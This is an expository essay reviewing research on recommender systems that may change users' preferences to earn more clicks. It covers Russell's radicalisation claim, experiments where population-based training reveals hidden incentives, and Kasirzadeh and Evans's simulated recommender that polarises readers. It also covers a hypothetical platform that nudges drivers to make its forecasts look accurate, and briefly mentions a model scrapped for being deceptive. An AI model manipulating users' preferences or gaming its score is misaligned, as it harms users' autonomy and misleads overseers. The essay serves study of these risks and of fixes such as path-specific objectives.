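Some participants in the 2021 discussion thought the interesting part of Russell's claim was that algorithms radicalise people "intentionally". Others found it unclear what intention could mean for software. One of them argued that training produces the model that scores best, so if changing users is a good way to score well, it doesn't matter whether the model intends to do it. The A/B test supports this, because it can select a version that steers users even if that version has no representation of them. Russell doesn't accuse the programmers of intending the effect either. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he regards it as a by-product of how the algorithms work, though he thinks the money they make puts pressure on companies not to change them.

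Another participant posed a better question, without the word "intention", as a thought experiment. If extreme political content had no effect on how predictable people's views were, would training still select a model that showed them so much of it? The participant guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks straight away.

Later evidence supports at least part of that guess. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election, in which an engagement-based algorithm amplified moral and emotional posts and posts favouring the user's own group. If a heated post gets a click with probability 0.5 and a calm one with probability 0.4, a myopic system shows the heated one, even if that post doesn't change the reader. We should therefore expect a feed full of extreme material whether or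 not Russell is right.

A better sign of steering would be a system that repeatedly shows people things they are *less* likely to click on and then earns more from them later. Making a platform's system more myopic should help if it steers people for the sake of later clicks, but if extreme posts simply get more clicks at once, a more myopic system will go on showing them.

### From the incentive to the damage

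Russell's historical claim requires much more than the five premises. It also requires that the systems platforms ran in the 2010s could learn to steer people, that they changed enough people to move national politics, and that those people ended up with different views than they would have had otherwise. Russell offers no evidence for any of these points in the passage where he makes the claim.

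Others repeated the claim, with varying confidence. In January 2020 Quanta Magazine wrote that YouTube's algorithm had been helping to polarise and radicalise people to keep them watching. It cited a researcher who had watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies, after which YouTube offered her white supremacist rants. She noticed the same escalation outside politics, from jogging to ultramarathons. Her experience is good evidence of what YouTube recommended to her, but it isn't evidence that viewers came to want ultramarathons, or that the system had learned to change what they wanted. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Russell's book, was more careful and wrote that the algorithms had "arguably" done much damage.

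Several field studies challenge the strong version of this argument, including a study of YouTube that Brown (2024) reported in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*. In a report for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan also warns against blaming either algorithms or human behaviour alone for problems that arise from both together. Politicians, for instance, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. That could coarsen public life even if no recommender had changed readers' preferences to get more clicks.

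### Machines built to satisfy preferences

Later in the book, Russell proposes that machines should have only one objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible. They should start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. He sees that this brings the problem back, because an intelligent machine might deliberately modify people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He gives the click-through case as his example.

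Suppose Harriet values a day's hiking at 10 and a day of television at 4, but it rains half the time, and a hike in the rain is worth nothing to her. A robot that arranges hikes achieves 5 on average. If it got her to value television at 8, it could achieve 8 every day. By her original preferences, though, a day of television is still worth only 4, which is less than she would have got from the hikes. The robot therefore gains by changing her preferences only if its results are scored by the new ones.

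Russell says machines should implement people's *current* preferences and keep up as those change, but admits it isn't clear whose preferences should count when a decision will itself change them. Doctors already face this problem, because people's wishes about end-of-life treatment often shift dramatically once they are seriously ill. Ulysses solved it in advance by having his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his requests once he heard the Sirens.

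Russell thinks that forbidding machines to affect preferences at all won't work, since any useful robot will change its owner's experiences and so, to some extent, what the owner wants. He suggests instead that machines learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable. He specifies processes because wanting a particular change often amounts to having the new preference already. If Harriet says she wishes she wanted less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act accordingly. Travelling widely or joining a lively intellectual community is different, because people may welcome the experience without knowing how it will change their preferences. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral. He adds that neutrality isn't enough, since few people expect, for example, that hitting themselves on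 the head will improve their preferences.

By this standard, whether a feed is acceptable depends on how it changed someone's tastes. A user might accept a change that came from browsing widely but reject the same change if a click maximiser had engineered it. But a machine could also change these meta-preferences, making its task easier by making people more relaxed about how their tastes change. Shah doubts that anyone could build a completely correct model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, though he thinks people might be able to correct a machine's mistakes as they came up. That safeguard is weakest when a machine has successfully changed people's preferences, because they may see nothing to correct.

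Russell doesn't oppose every deliberate attempt to change what people want. He expects regulators to prohibit designs that consistently manipulate preferences, and urges "extreme caution" about using machines to make people more altruistic. But he argues that people will need a cultural movement towards autonomy to avoid becoming dependent on machines, and acknowledges that this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale. He has since worked with Carroll and colleagues on a narrower proposal. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes it as a way for companies to choose algorithms that more closely follow the natural evolution of users' preferences.

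In 2026 Russell was still campaigning for a different way of building AI in general. An August profile in Air Mail describes him as having long argued that a relatively straightforward change of approach would keep most of the benefits and reduce the risk. He sounded less hopeful after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The headline of The Information's article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* comes from him.

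## Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's news recommender

In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built small simulations of a process much like the A/B test in Russell's endnote. They took learners that consider only their score at the present step and added a second process that copies the most successful learners. They found that some learners began to accept a lower score now for a higher one later, although nobody had changed what the score measured.

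Krueger and colleagues also raise the general worry that whenever training relies on human feedback, a system can do better by altering people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Hidden incentives

When a crash-prediction program trained in summer is used in winter, snow shifts its data. A collision alarm shifts its own data, because drivers who hear it brake and the crash it predicted doesn't happen. This is called auto-induced distributional shift, and here it is the alarm's purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such predictions, gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness in time to prevent it. Since these shifts can be useful, Krueger and colleagues object only when a system raises its score through one that its designers didn't intend.

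Statisticians call a change in who uses the system *covariate shift* and a change in what a given user clicks *concept shift*. Only concept shift can involve a change in a user's tastes.

An incentive can exist but be hidden from a learner. For example, any program would score better on its final test if it memorised the answers, so researchers keep the test away from it during training. The incentive is still there, and leaking the test would reveal it. Krueger and colleagues worry that many systems behave well only because something hides an incentive from them, and that engineers who don't know this may reveal it by changing the training method.

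Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to change people's preferences over rewarding a system for keeping those preferences fixed, because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues later penalised certain preference shifts directly instead.

Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests" to rule out results that come only from a weak learner. These are environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

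### Guessing badly now to guess well later

In the first test, the learner guesses two numbers at every step, with no information to base its guesses on. Both numbers average zero, and the second always has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but it is exactly zero if the learner's previous guess for the *second* number was above 0.5. The learner is scored on its squared error, and lower is better.

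The intended solution is to guess zero for both numbers, which gives an expected error of σ² + 1 per step. Guessing zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the error, but it removes the variance of the first number at the next step. The expected error is then about 1.25, which is lower than the intended solution's whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

An ordinary learner shouldn't discover how its guess affects the next step. After each step, it adjusts its guesses in the direction that would have reduced the error it just made, and that error doesn't depend on what happens next. In the experiments, ordinary learners almost never chose the bad guess.

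Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers normally use to tune a program's settings. It runs many learners side by side. After a fixed interval it ranks them, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learners' parameters, the numbers that determine their guesses.

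With this addition, and enough learners, the population often failed the test. A learner that drifts above 0.5 by chance faces an easier task than the others, so it looks like a better predictor. The method then copies that learner, which spreads its bad guess. This happens even though no part of the procedure looks ahead, because the procedure compares learners after their earlier guesses have taken effect.

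### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test is a repeated game in which the learner's opponent is its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did at the previous step, defecting raises its current reward by half a point and lowers its next reward by a full point. Always defecting therefore earns −1/2 a step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. With a discount factor above 1/2, the learner should cooperate. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should defect, and it passes the test if it does.

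The names are a little unfortunate, since "cooperation" usually sounds good. Here it means that the recommender gives up clicks today to have a more profitable user tomorrow, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering.

Plain learners passed this test too, but learners under population-based training often failed. They failed more often when the method copied learners at shorter intervals and when populations were larger, which made them more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy.

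Puzzlingly, they failed even when the method copied learners after every step and so never compared them over a longer period. An example in the paper's appendix helps explain why. Five learners are cooperating and earning 0 each when one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 because its previous move was cooperation, so the method copies it over one of the others. At the next step the new defector also earns 1/2, because its own previous move was cooperation, but the original defector now earns −1/2 because its previous move was defection. One step later both earn −1/2, which is less than the cooperators get, and the method starts to replace them with cooperators.

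There seem to be two ways to reveal the incentive. One is to reward results over a longer period, and the other is to exploit the fact that a learner cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago. Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate them. In one, they replaced the copying with a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusted the learners according to their total reward over each interval. Those learners failed only when the interval was longer than one step.

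The other experiment used Q-learning with no outer process. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If both previous moves were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that has been cooperating for a while mostly receives the reward for cooperating twice in a row, which is 0, and one that has been defecting mostly receives the reward for defecting twice in a row, which is −1/2. This can make the two actions look about equally good. In three of the five runs the paper presents in detail, the learner went on cooperating 80–90% of the time.

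Across a larger set, 10 of 30 runs failed in this way, and the failures persisted in much longer runs. But Krueger and colleagues had contrived the starting conditions, giving the learner one false memory of defecting and losing half a point, and setting its first "previous move" to cooperation. Without that setup, the learner always ended up defecting. The experiment shows that a Q-learner can behave non-myopically even with a discount factor of zero, but not that ordinary Q-learners are likely to do so.

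The paper proposes *context swapping* as a remedy. With ten learners and ten copies of the game, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner to arrive gets the full point. Under population-based training, this puts the cooperating learner at a further disadvantage because it has helped a competitor. A company does much the same thing when it reassigns users to the two versions in an A/B test at every visit.

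Context swapping brought the results on both unit tests back almost to the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The simulated news site

The news site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and users of the more loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network, trained to predict which article each user will click, chooses the article for the top position. The user then clicks on something according to their interests, and two things change:

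- The loyalty of that type of user goes up or down in proportion to its interest in the top article.
- Its interest in that kind of article goes up, whatever the article was, and its other interests shrink to make room.

Krueger and colleagues base the second rule on the illusory truth effect. Psychologists have found that seeing a fake news story even once makes people more likely to think it accurate, unless it is wildly implausible. This is rather weak support for the rule, because someone can come to believe a story without wanting to read more like it. Krueger and colleagues say only that future interest "presumably" rises.

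Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the site and the same initial users. Every ten steps, population-based training replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner than those trained without it, but their users' interests also drifted earlier, faster and further. Their audience changed faster too, and typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

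The rules of the simulation guarantee some drift, so the finding is that the training method increases it while the score stays the same. More accurate recommenders might move users more simply by showing them their favourite topic more consistently. Krueger and colleagues partly address this by comparing recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Recommenders under population-based training caused *less* drift than the plain ones below 60% accuracy, and more above it. The paper's explanation is that only fairly strong predictors can pick up the incentive.

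The size of the effect is harder to trust than its direction. As printed, the equations scale each user's interests so that no type of article could get more than about 24% of that user's clicks. That would make 60% accuracy impossible, so the actual simulation presumably scaled them differently. The results held up only when the audience began roughly evenly mixed and changed faster than users' interests did. In the main experiment, the rate set for changes in loyalty was ten times the rate for changes in interest. The simulation is therefore better evidence about systems that change their audience than about systems that change what people want.

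Context swapping didn't work on the news site. It relies on the copies of the site being alike, but once they have drifted apart, the best recommendation on one may be a poor one on the next. Swapping had no noticeable effect on drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning in plain recommenders.

### Drift without an incentive

A separate line of work in statistics shows how much a myopic system can change its users by accident. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded it with *Performative Prediction* (2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

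Their simplest example is a biased coin, which can stand for a reader deciding whether to click on a sports story. A sports fan clicks with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu + \varepsilon\theta,$$

where μ is the fan's existing inclination, the model forecasts a click rate of ½ + θ, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Readers who dislike sport are the mirror image, with minus signs. Perdomo and colleagues compare three ways of choosing θ. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, so that a fan would click 70% of the time if forecasts had no influence:

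| How θ is chosen | θ | Forecast | Actual clicks | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring any influence | μ | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retraining until nothing changes | μ/(1 − ε) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Minimising error after release | μ/(1 − 2ε) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The retrained model reaches 75% in small steps. It forecasts 70% and observes 74%, so it next forecasts 74% and observes 74.8%, and so on. At each step it only fits the latest clicks. It never gains by choosing a forecast for its effect on readers, but fans still end up clicking five percentage points more often than they otherwise would.

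The model in the last row does steer. It forecasts 83% when the true figure is 77%, yet it has the lowest error because the exaggeration makes both kinds of reader more consistent. But ordinary retraining contributes five points, and steering adds less than two. If ε were larger, steering would account for a greater share.

Checking the retrained model's forecasts wouldn't reveal its effect, because the forecasts are exactly right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable point to an echo chamber, where what we hear doesn't challenge what we believe. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find forecasts that influence outcomes and still pass strict tests of this kind, but warns that such forecasts aren't always desirable.

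Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down if the influence of forecasts is weak enough and the measure of error is well behaved. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed this year that many ordinary methods of continual learning reach a kind of stability however strongly predictions affect people. The stable result is a random mixture of all the models used along the way, and there may have to be a great many of them. Stability here means that the model and its users have stopped changing each other, but the users may not have returned to how they were at the start.

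*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) follows people's interests more directly. In its model, a user's interest in an item rises a little with each click and falls a little each time they see the item and ignore it. Under fairly mild conditions, interest in anything the system keeps showing will eventually rise or fall without limit. This happens even if the system picks items at random, although it then happens slowly.

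Jiang and colleagues also simulated five recommenders. One knew the user's current interests perfectly and always showed the five items with the highest interest. It was as myopic as a recommender can be, but it drove interests to extremes faster than random choice or either of two bandit algorithms that had to learn what the user liked. An extreme here is a very strong like or dislike of an item, not a political position. The only faster recommender chose items by how quickly interest in them would grow, and it also earned the most clicks in the long run. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that the system needn't show any one of them indefinitely.

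*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a user whose tastes move a little towards each item recommended, while the system treats those tastes as fixed. If the system recommends items at random, every user's tastes end up at the average of the catalogue. If it nearly always recommends its best guess, each user ends up attached to a single item, which depends on their initial tastes. The change between these patterns can be abrupt. In one example with three items, raising the system's preference for its best guess by about a seventh made three users end up with different tastes instead of the same ones. The system's estimate of a user's tastes also becomes correct in the long run, even though it wrongly treats them as fixed, because the estimate and the tastes settle at the same point.

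Random recommendations are therefore not a neutral baseline in either model. But both studies assume that exposure changes tastes rather than measuring whether it does.

Something similar has happened on a real short-video platform. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a field experiment with "sleep reminders" meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo suggests that the campaign revealed a high demand for the promoted content, which the algorithm would not have detected from routine behaviour, and that the algorithm then adjusted its recommendations to match. On this account, the demand already existed, so the algorithm learned about its users' preferences and need not have changed them.

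### What steering adds

Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain from steering. If the firm chooses a model for its accuracy on past data, the model's error after release is at most 4*LP* higher than the lowest possible error, where *P* is the firm's performative power and *L* measures how sharply the error responds to changes in the data.

Competition reduces that power but doesn't return users to where they would have been. Hardt and colleagues study a market in which users divide evenly among firms that all want the same thing. As the number of firms grows, none of them can gain by steering, and the market approaches the point a single firm would reach by retraining. In the sports example, many competing firms would leave fans clicking 75% of the time, compared with 77% under a monopoly and 70% if forecasts had no influence. If the firms colluded,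 they would get the monopoly's result.

Performative power can also be large when nobody's tastes have changed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report experiments in which consistently moving a search result down the page distorted traffic at the top position by as much as 66%. People who click on whatever comes first will shift traffic in this way even if their tastes stay the same.

Most researchers in this field don't regard steering as a fault. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. The best such model will exploit its own influence whenever that reduces error, and a model that does so fails Krueger and colleagues' first test.

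Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe how a company could use this deliberately. In their hypothetical example, a ride-sharing platform wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers will use its app while driving. It predicts each driver's use a week ahead and shows the insurer the figures. During the week it sends drivers more or fewer notifications to push them towards the predictions, and at the end it shows the insurer how accurate the predictions were.

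For a given kind of driver, the expected squared error is then

$$\tilde\sigma^2 + (\text{push} + \text{bias})^2 + \text{variance of the model},$$

where σ̃² is the remaining scatter in drivers' behaviour, the push is the average change that the platform causes, and the bias is the drivers' true average minus the average prediction. If such drivers would have used the app for 6 minutes a day and the model says 10, the bias is −4 and adds 16 to the error. Pushing them up by 4 minutes removes that entirely, while pushing them up by 8 overshoots and brings the 16 back. Even an unbiased model can look better if the notifications make drivers more alike.

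The platform gets credit for accuracy by making some drivers more dangerous, which an insurer doesn't want. Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that any company has done this, but they argue that the buyer would find it hard to detect. An ordinary A/B test would spread the manipulated drivers evenly over both groups, so their effect would cancel out. The scheme also only has to change drivers' behaviour temporarily, and can leave their preferences as they were. If the notifications stop after the sale, the insurer gets only the accuracy the model has on its own.

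## Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising recommender

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's learners optimised their score on the current step alone, so they gave up a good score now for a better one later only under special conditions. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the more obvious case, a recommender that optimises for future clicks over a whole session. Their paper, first released in 2021 and published in 2023, gives a formal argument that such a recommender can gain by changing its users, and a simulation in which one learns to do so. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender changes a user's opinions or tastes because the change raises later reward.

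### The path through the user

Two students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a media platform. It shows them the same three articles about politics at their university, and both click on all three, so their records are identical. But Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the platform shows them an article about federal politics, Alice is much more likely to click on it. The click records can't explain this difference, so a model of the platform needs another variable for each user's interests, which the software never observes.

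To show where this variable fits, Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a *causal influence diagram*. This is a chart with arrows from causes to effects, in which some points are decisions and others are rewards. Interests affect clicks, as Alice and Bob show. What people read also affects their interests. Together these arrows make a path:

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → later reward

The path means that the recommender could affect its reward by changing the user's interests, but not that doing so would increase the reward. If people clicked equally often whatever their interests were, the path would still be there, but the recommender would gain nothing by changing those interests.

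The paper defines two terms, one for what a system could learn and one for what it does. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can influence the user's interests in some way that would raise its expected reward. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. A system may never exploit learnable tampering, even if the incentive is revealed to it, for instance because it settles on a policy that is good but not optimal.

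The definition of exploitation doesn't depend on what software intends, but it covers a lot of harmless behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a singer's posts get unusually high engagement, and a recommender might learn to show them to people with no interest in the singer because some will become fans. That is tampering by the definition, even if the new fans are delighted. Holding back someone's favourite topic for a day so that they don't tire of it also counts.

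In the 2021 version, Kasirzadeh and Evans concluded that a media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly not commercially viable. Reinforcement learning has little point here unless the system can observe how users responded to earlier recommendations, and those responses depend on their interests. A platform could remove the problem by rewarding something other than engagement, but they thought no commercial platform would. Their conclusion is too quick, because a causal diagram can show a path from recommendations through users' interests to the reward without showing that changing those interests would raise the reward. That depends on how people respond.

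### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

AI safety researchers had already studied *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the function that scores it. For example, a cleaning robot might alter the setting for how many points a clean room is worth. A recommender's users can look like part of its reward function, since they decide whether a recommendation earns a reward.

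Kasirzadeh and Evans reject this comparison. A click is worth one point both before and after the tampering. The tampering changes how likely the user is to click, and the user is part of the system's environment. They therefore call user tampering *transition tampering*, after the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state.

Most proposed fixes for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with has no direct effect on what the system observes next. This assumption fails for recommenders, because a user's interests affect the next click, and a recommender learns from clicks. If designers removed every trace of the user's response, the recommender couldn't learn which recommendations worked.

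One fix that might transfer is for the designers to first build a model of the user's interests, then reward the system for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks it gets. But if someone took up politics of their own accord, the system would go on treating them as uninterested. To update the model safely, the designers would have to tell natural changes in interest from those caused by tampering, a problem Carroll and colleagues have worked on.

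### Thirty articles and five readers

In the simulation, a recommender shows a reader 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns a point for each click. There are five kinds of reader, with these chances of clicking at the start:

| Reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
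| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, the program multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. It does the same to a right-wing reader's chance of clicking on right-wing articles when they see a left-wing one. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped all click probabilities at 0.75, because it would be unrealistic for readers to click on everything from their own side.

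The recommender uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, which makes it long-horizon. Its only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the reader clicked on. Industrial systems would need a neural network, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler table-based method because it provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have converged on a harmless policy even when tampering would have produced more reward.

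They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 sessions with each kind of reader. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing mainly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the readers' politics. Next it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but hardened their preferences. It then went back to left-wing articles, which now got more clicks. It did the same with right-wing readers, with the sides reversed.

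Some arithmetic shows why this pays. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the click rate by 1.1, a figure invented for this example, and leave out the opening stage. Seven right-wing articles are enough to take a strong left-wing reader from 0.4 to the cap. The whole session then earns

$$7 \times 0.1 + 23 \times 0.75 = 17.95$$

clicks on average, compared with 12 for showing left-wing articles throughout. But if the factor were below about 1.026, even a single opposing article would cost more clicks than it brought in.

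The recommender didn't tamper with the centrist because the simulation's rules give articles no effect on a centrist's interests. The result is therefore not evidence about how persuadable centrists are. The partisans become polarised only in the sense that they click more on their own side's articles. They remain just as willing to click on the other side's, and the simulation has no separate measure of their opinions.

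Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained recommender with two simpler ones. One always chose a source at random. The other did so for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate so far, roughly like a bandit algorithm. For the centrist, whose interests never change, the rules imply an average of 8 clicks from random choice and at most about 10.7 from the bandit-style recommender.

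The paper describes the bandit-style recommender's cumulative rewards as similar to those of the recommender that tampers, but this isn't clean evidence that tampering gains little. The bandit-style recommender's ten random choices include about three articles that oppose a partisan reader's views. These accidentally harden the reader's views, which then earns the recommender more reward.

The run of opposing articles in the middle of the session is better evidence of tampering. If articles didn't change readers, a recommender that had already identified a left-wing reader would gain nothing by showing them one right-wing article after another. So the learned policy meets the paper's definition of exploitation, whatever the totals.

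### Do opposing views harden people's own?

The simulated readers react to opposing articles by moving further towards their own side, which political scientists call a backfire effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their version is greatly simplified but based on real findings. The main one comes from a field experiment on Twitter, reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side.

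Republicans whom the researchers invited to follow the liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Among the few who could answer every question about the messages, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but chance could explain the change. Bail and colleagues didn't study independents, and they warn against assuming that opposing views polarise people in every setting. They also couldn't tell whether the Republicans moved because they saw opposing views or simply because they saw more politics.

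Even taken at face value, this effect is much weaker than the one the simulation assumes. Participants who saw everything got about 720 messages in a month, and only one party's views clearly shifted. The simulated recommender needs to shift users on both sides within a few articles. The experiment also measured people's views on policy, and someone whose views harden doesn't necessarily click on more articles from their own side.

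Most later research makes the assumption seem less plausible. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. Opposing news made people less hostile to the other party, and there was no evidence that the outlets' leanings changed their political opinions. Facebook's algorithm was also less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to them, whereas a recommender in the middle of the simulated strategy would show more of those posts.

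News outlets may provoke people less than politicians and activists do. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes this difference between the Facebook and Twitter experiments. But in *Exposure to extremely partisan news from the other political side* (2022), researchers paid liberals to read provocative sites such as Breitbart and conservatives to read ones such as Mother Jones, and found little evidence that either group's views hardened.

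Brendan Nyhan helped to start research on backfire with a 2010 study of factual corrections. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general that study's finding was, and that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. This is only indirect evidence about news feeds, since most political posts aren't corrections.

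The assumption holds under one narrower condition. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people which political issues mattered most to them, then had a language model write arguments against their positions. In five experiments, civil counterarguments never hardened people's attitudes, and some made them more moderate. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments were abusive. A recommender that learned to pick out the most insulting posts from the other side might therefore be able to polarise users, but choosing sources by their politics alone wouldn't be enough.

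Abusive posts might also get plenty of clicks or replies straight away. Buder et al. (2023), in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, ran three small experiments with German students in a discussion forum. The more a comment clashed with a student's views, the more likely the student was to reply, and in friendly forums this tendency was associated with more polarised attitudes. This supports the idea that conflict can polarise people, but it undermines another part of the simulation, in which opposing articles get few clicks. If people respond more to opposing posts than to agreeable ones, even a myopic system may harden their views.

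Real users can also cut the process short by blocking accounts. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* states its main finding in its title. The simulated readers can't avoid whatever comes next, and their changed interests never fade. In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), a meta-analysis of 77 attempts to reduce partisan animosity, the average effect was modest and disappeared within two weeks. Hardened views might last longer than softened ones. And a reader can get through 30 articles in an evening, so a recommender could benefit from a change that was gone by the following month, provided it was large enough.

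Sparr's later simulation, in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), takes its backfire effect from the same Twitter experiment, so it isn't independent support. Sparr considers recommenders that designers deliberately reward for moving users' beliefs, and says the work isn't meant to prove that anyone is doing this now, or even that current methods would allow it.

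The formal argument requires only some way of changing people that loses clicks at first but gains more later, such as turning people unfamiliar with a singer into fans, so it doesn't depend on backfire. The simulation shows that a capable long-horizon learner will find such an opportunity when the programmers have put one there. It doesn't show whether real feeds contain opportunities large enough to be worth taking.

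### Taking away the gain

If a system tampers with a user's interests because doing so increases its reward, its designers can try to stop rewarding it for effects produced through those interests. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a general way to do this. They call something *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are a good candidate, since few people would trust a company to specify which ones its users should have.

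Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. Farquhar and colleagues instead have the agent judge each plan as if the person would stay where they are. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way round. The agent still isn't trying to protect anyone. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it will take the short route, and it has no reason to rescue them.

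The same method would remove the gain from the polarising strategy in the earlier arithmetic. The recommender would score its plan as if the left-wing reader's click rate were still 0.4 after the seven right-wing articles. The plan would then be worth

$$7 \times 0.1 + 23 \times 0.4 = 9.9$$

clicks, less than the 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout.

This is close to the one fix that Kasirzadeh and Evans thought might transfer, and Farquhar and colleagues treat rewards from a frozen model of the user's preferences as a special case of their method. In the general version, the system can start each decision from the user's current interests and treat them as fixed only while it compares plans, so it could keep up with someone who became interested in politics on their own. It could also compare plans using a forecast of how those interests would develop under a default policy, such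 as random recommendations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions on Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulated news site. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The interests still drifted, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see.

The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides and can think for themselves. But they add that if the articles a person finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a system designed only to interest them will radicalise them without aiming to.

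In practice, designers also need a correct causal model and some way to observe people's beliefs. Beyond a single step, no experiment on real users can measure the score without further assumptions. The score combines the clicking history of someone who saw the articles with the interests the same person would have had without them, and nobody is ever in both conditions. A simulation can calculate the score, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulation represents people.

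Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. In their test, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the site, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. So the new method did not slow the shift in audience that Krueger and colleagues had found on the same site.

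## Carroll and colleagues on which preference changes to allow

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, tried to separate the preference changes a recommender is allowed to cause from those it should avoid. They focused on the incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, and proposed judging a system partly by the preferences its users would have had without it. In 2024, Carroll, Russell and others asked whose judgement should count when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. They compared eight answers and found serious faults in all of them.

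### Users who adopt convenient tastes

In the 2022 simulation, each item and each user's taste is a point on a circle. An item's value to a user, which Carroll and colleagues call engagement, is the cosine of the angle between the two points. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite points. At each step the recommender shows a feed of items from around the circle, and the user picks one, usually close to their taste.

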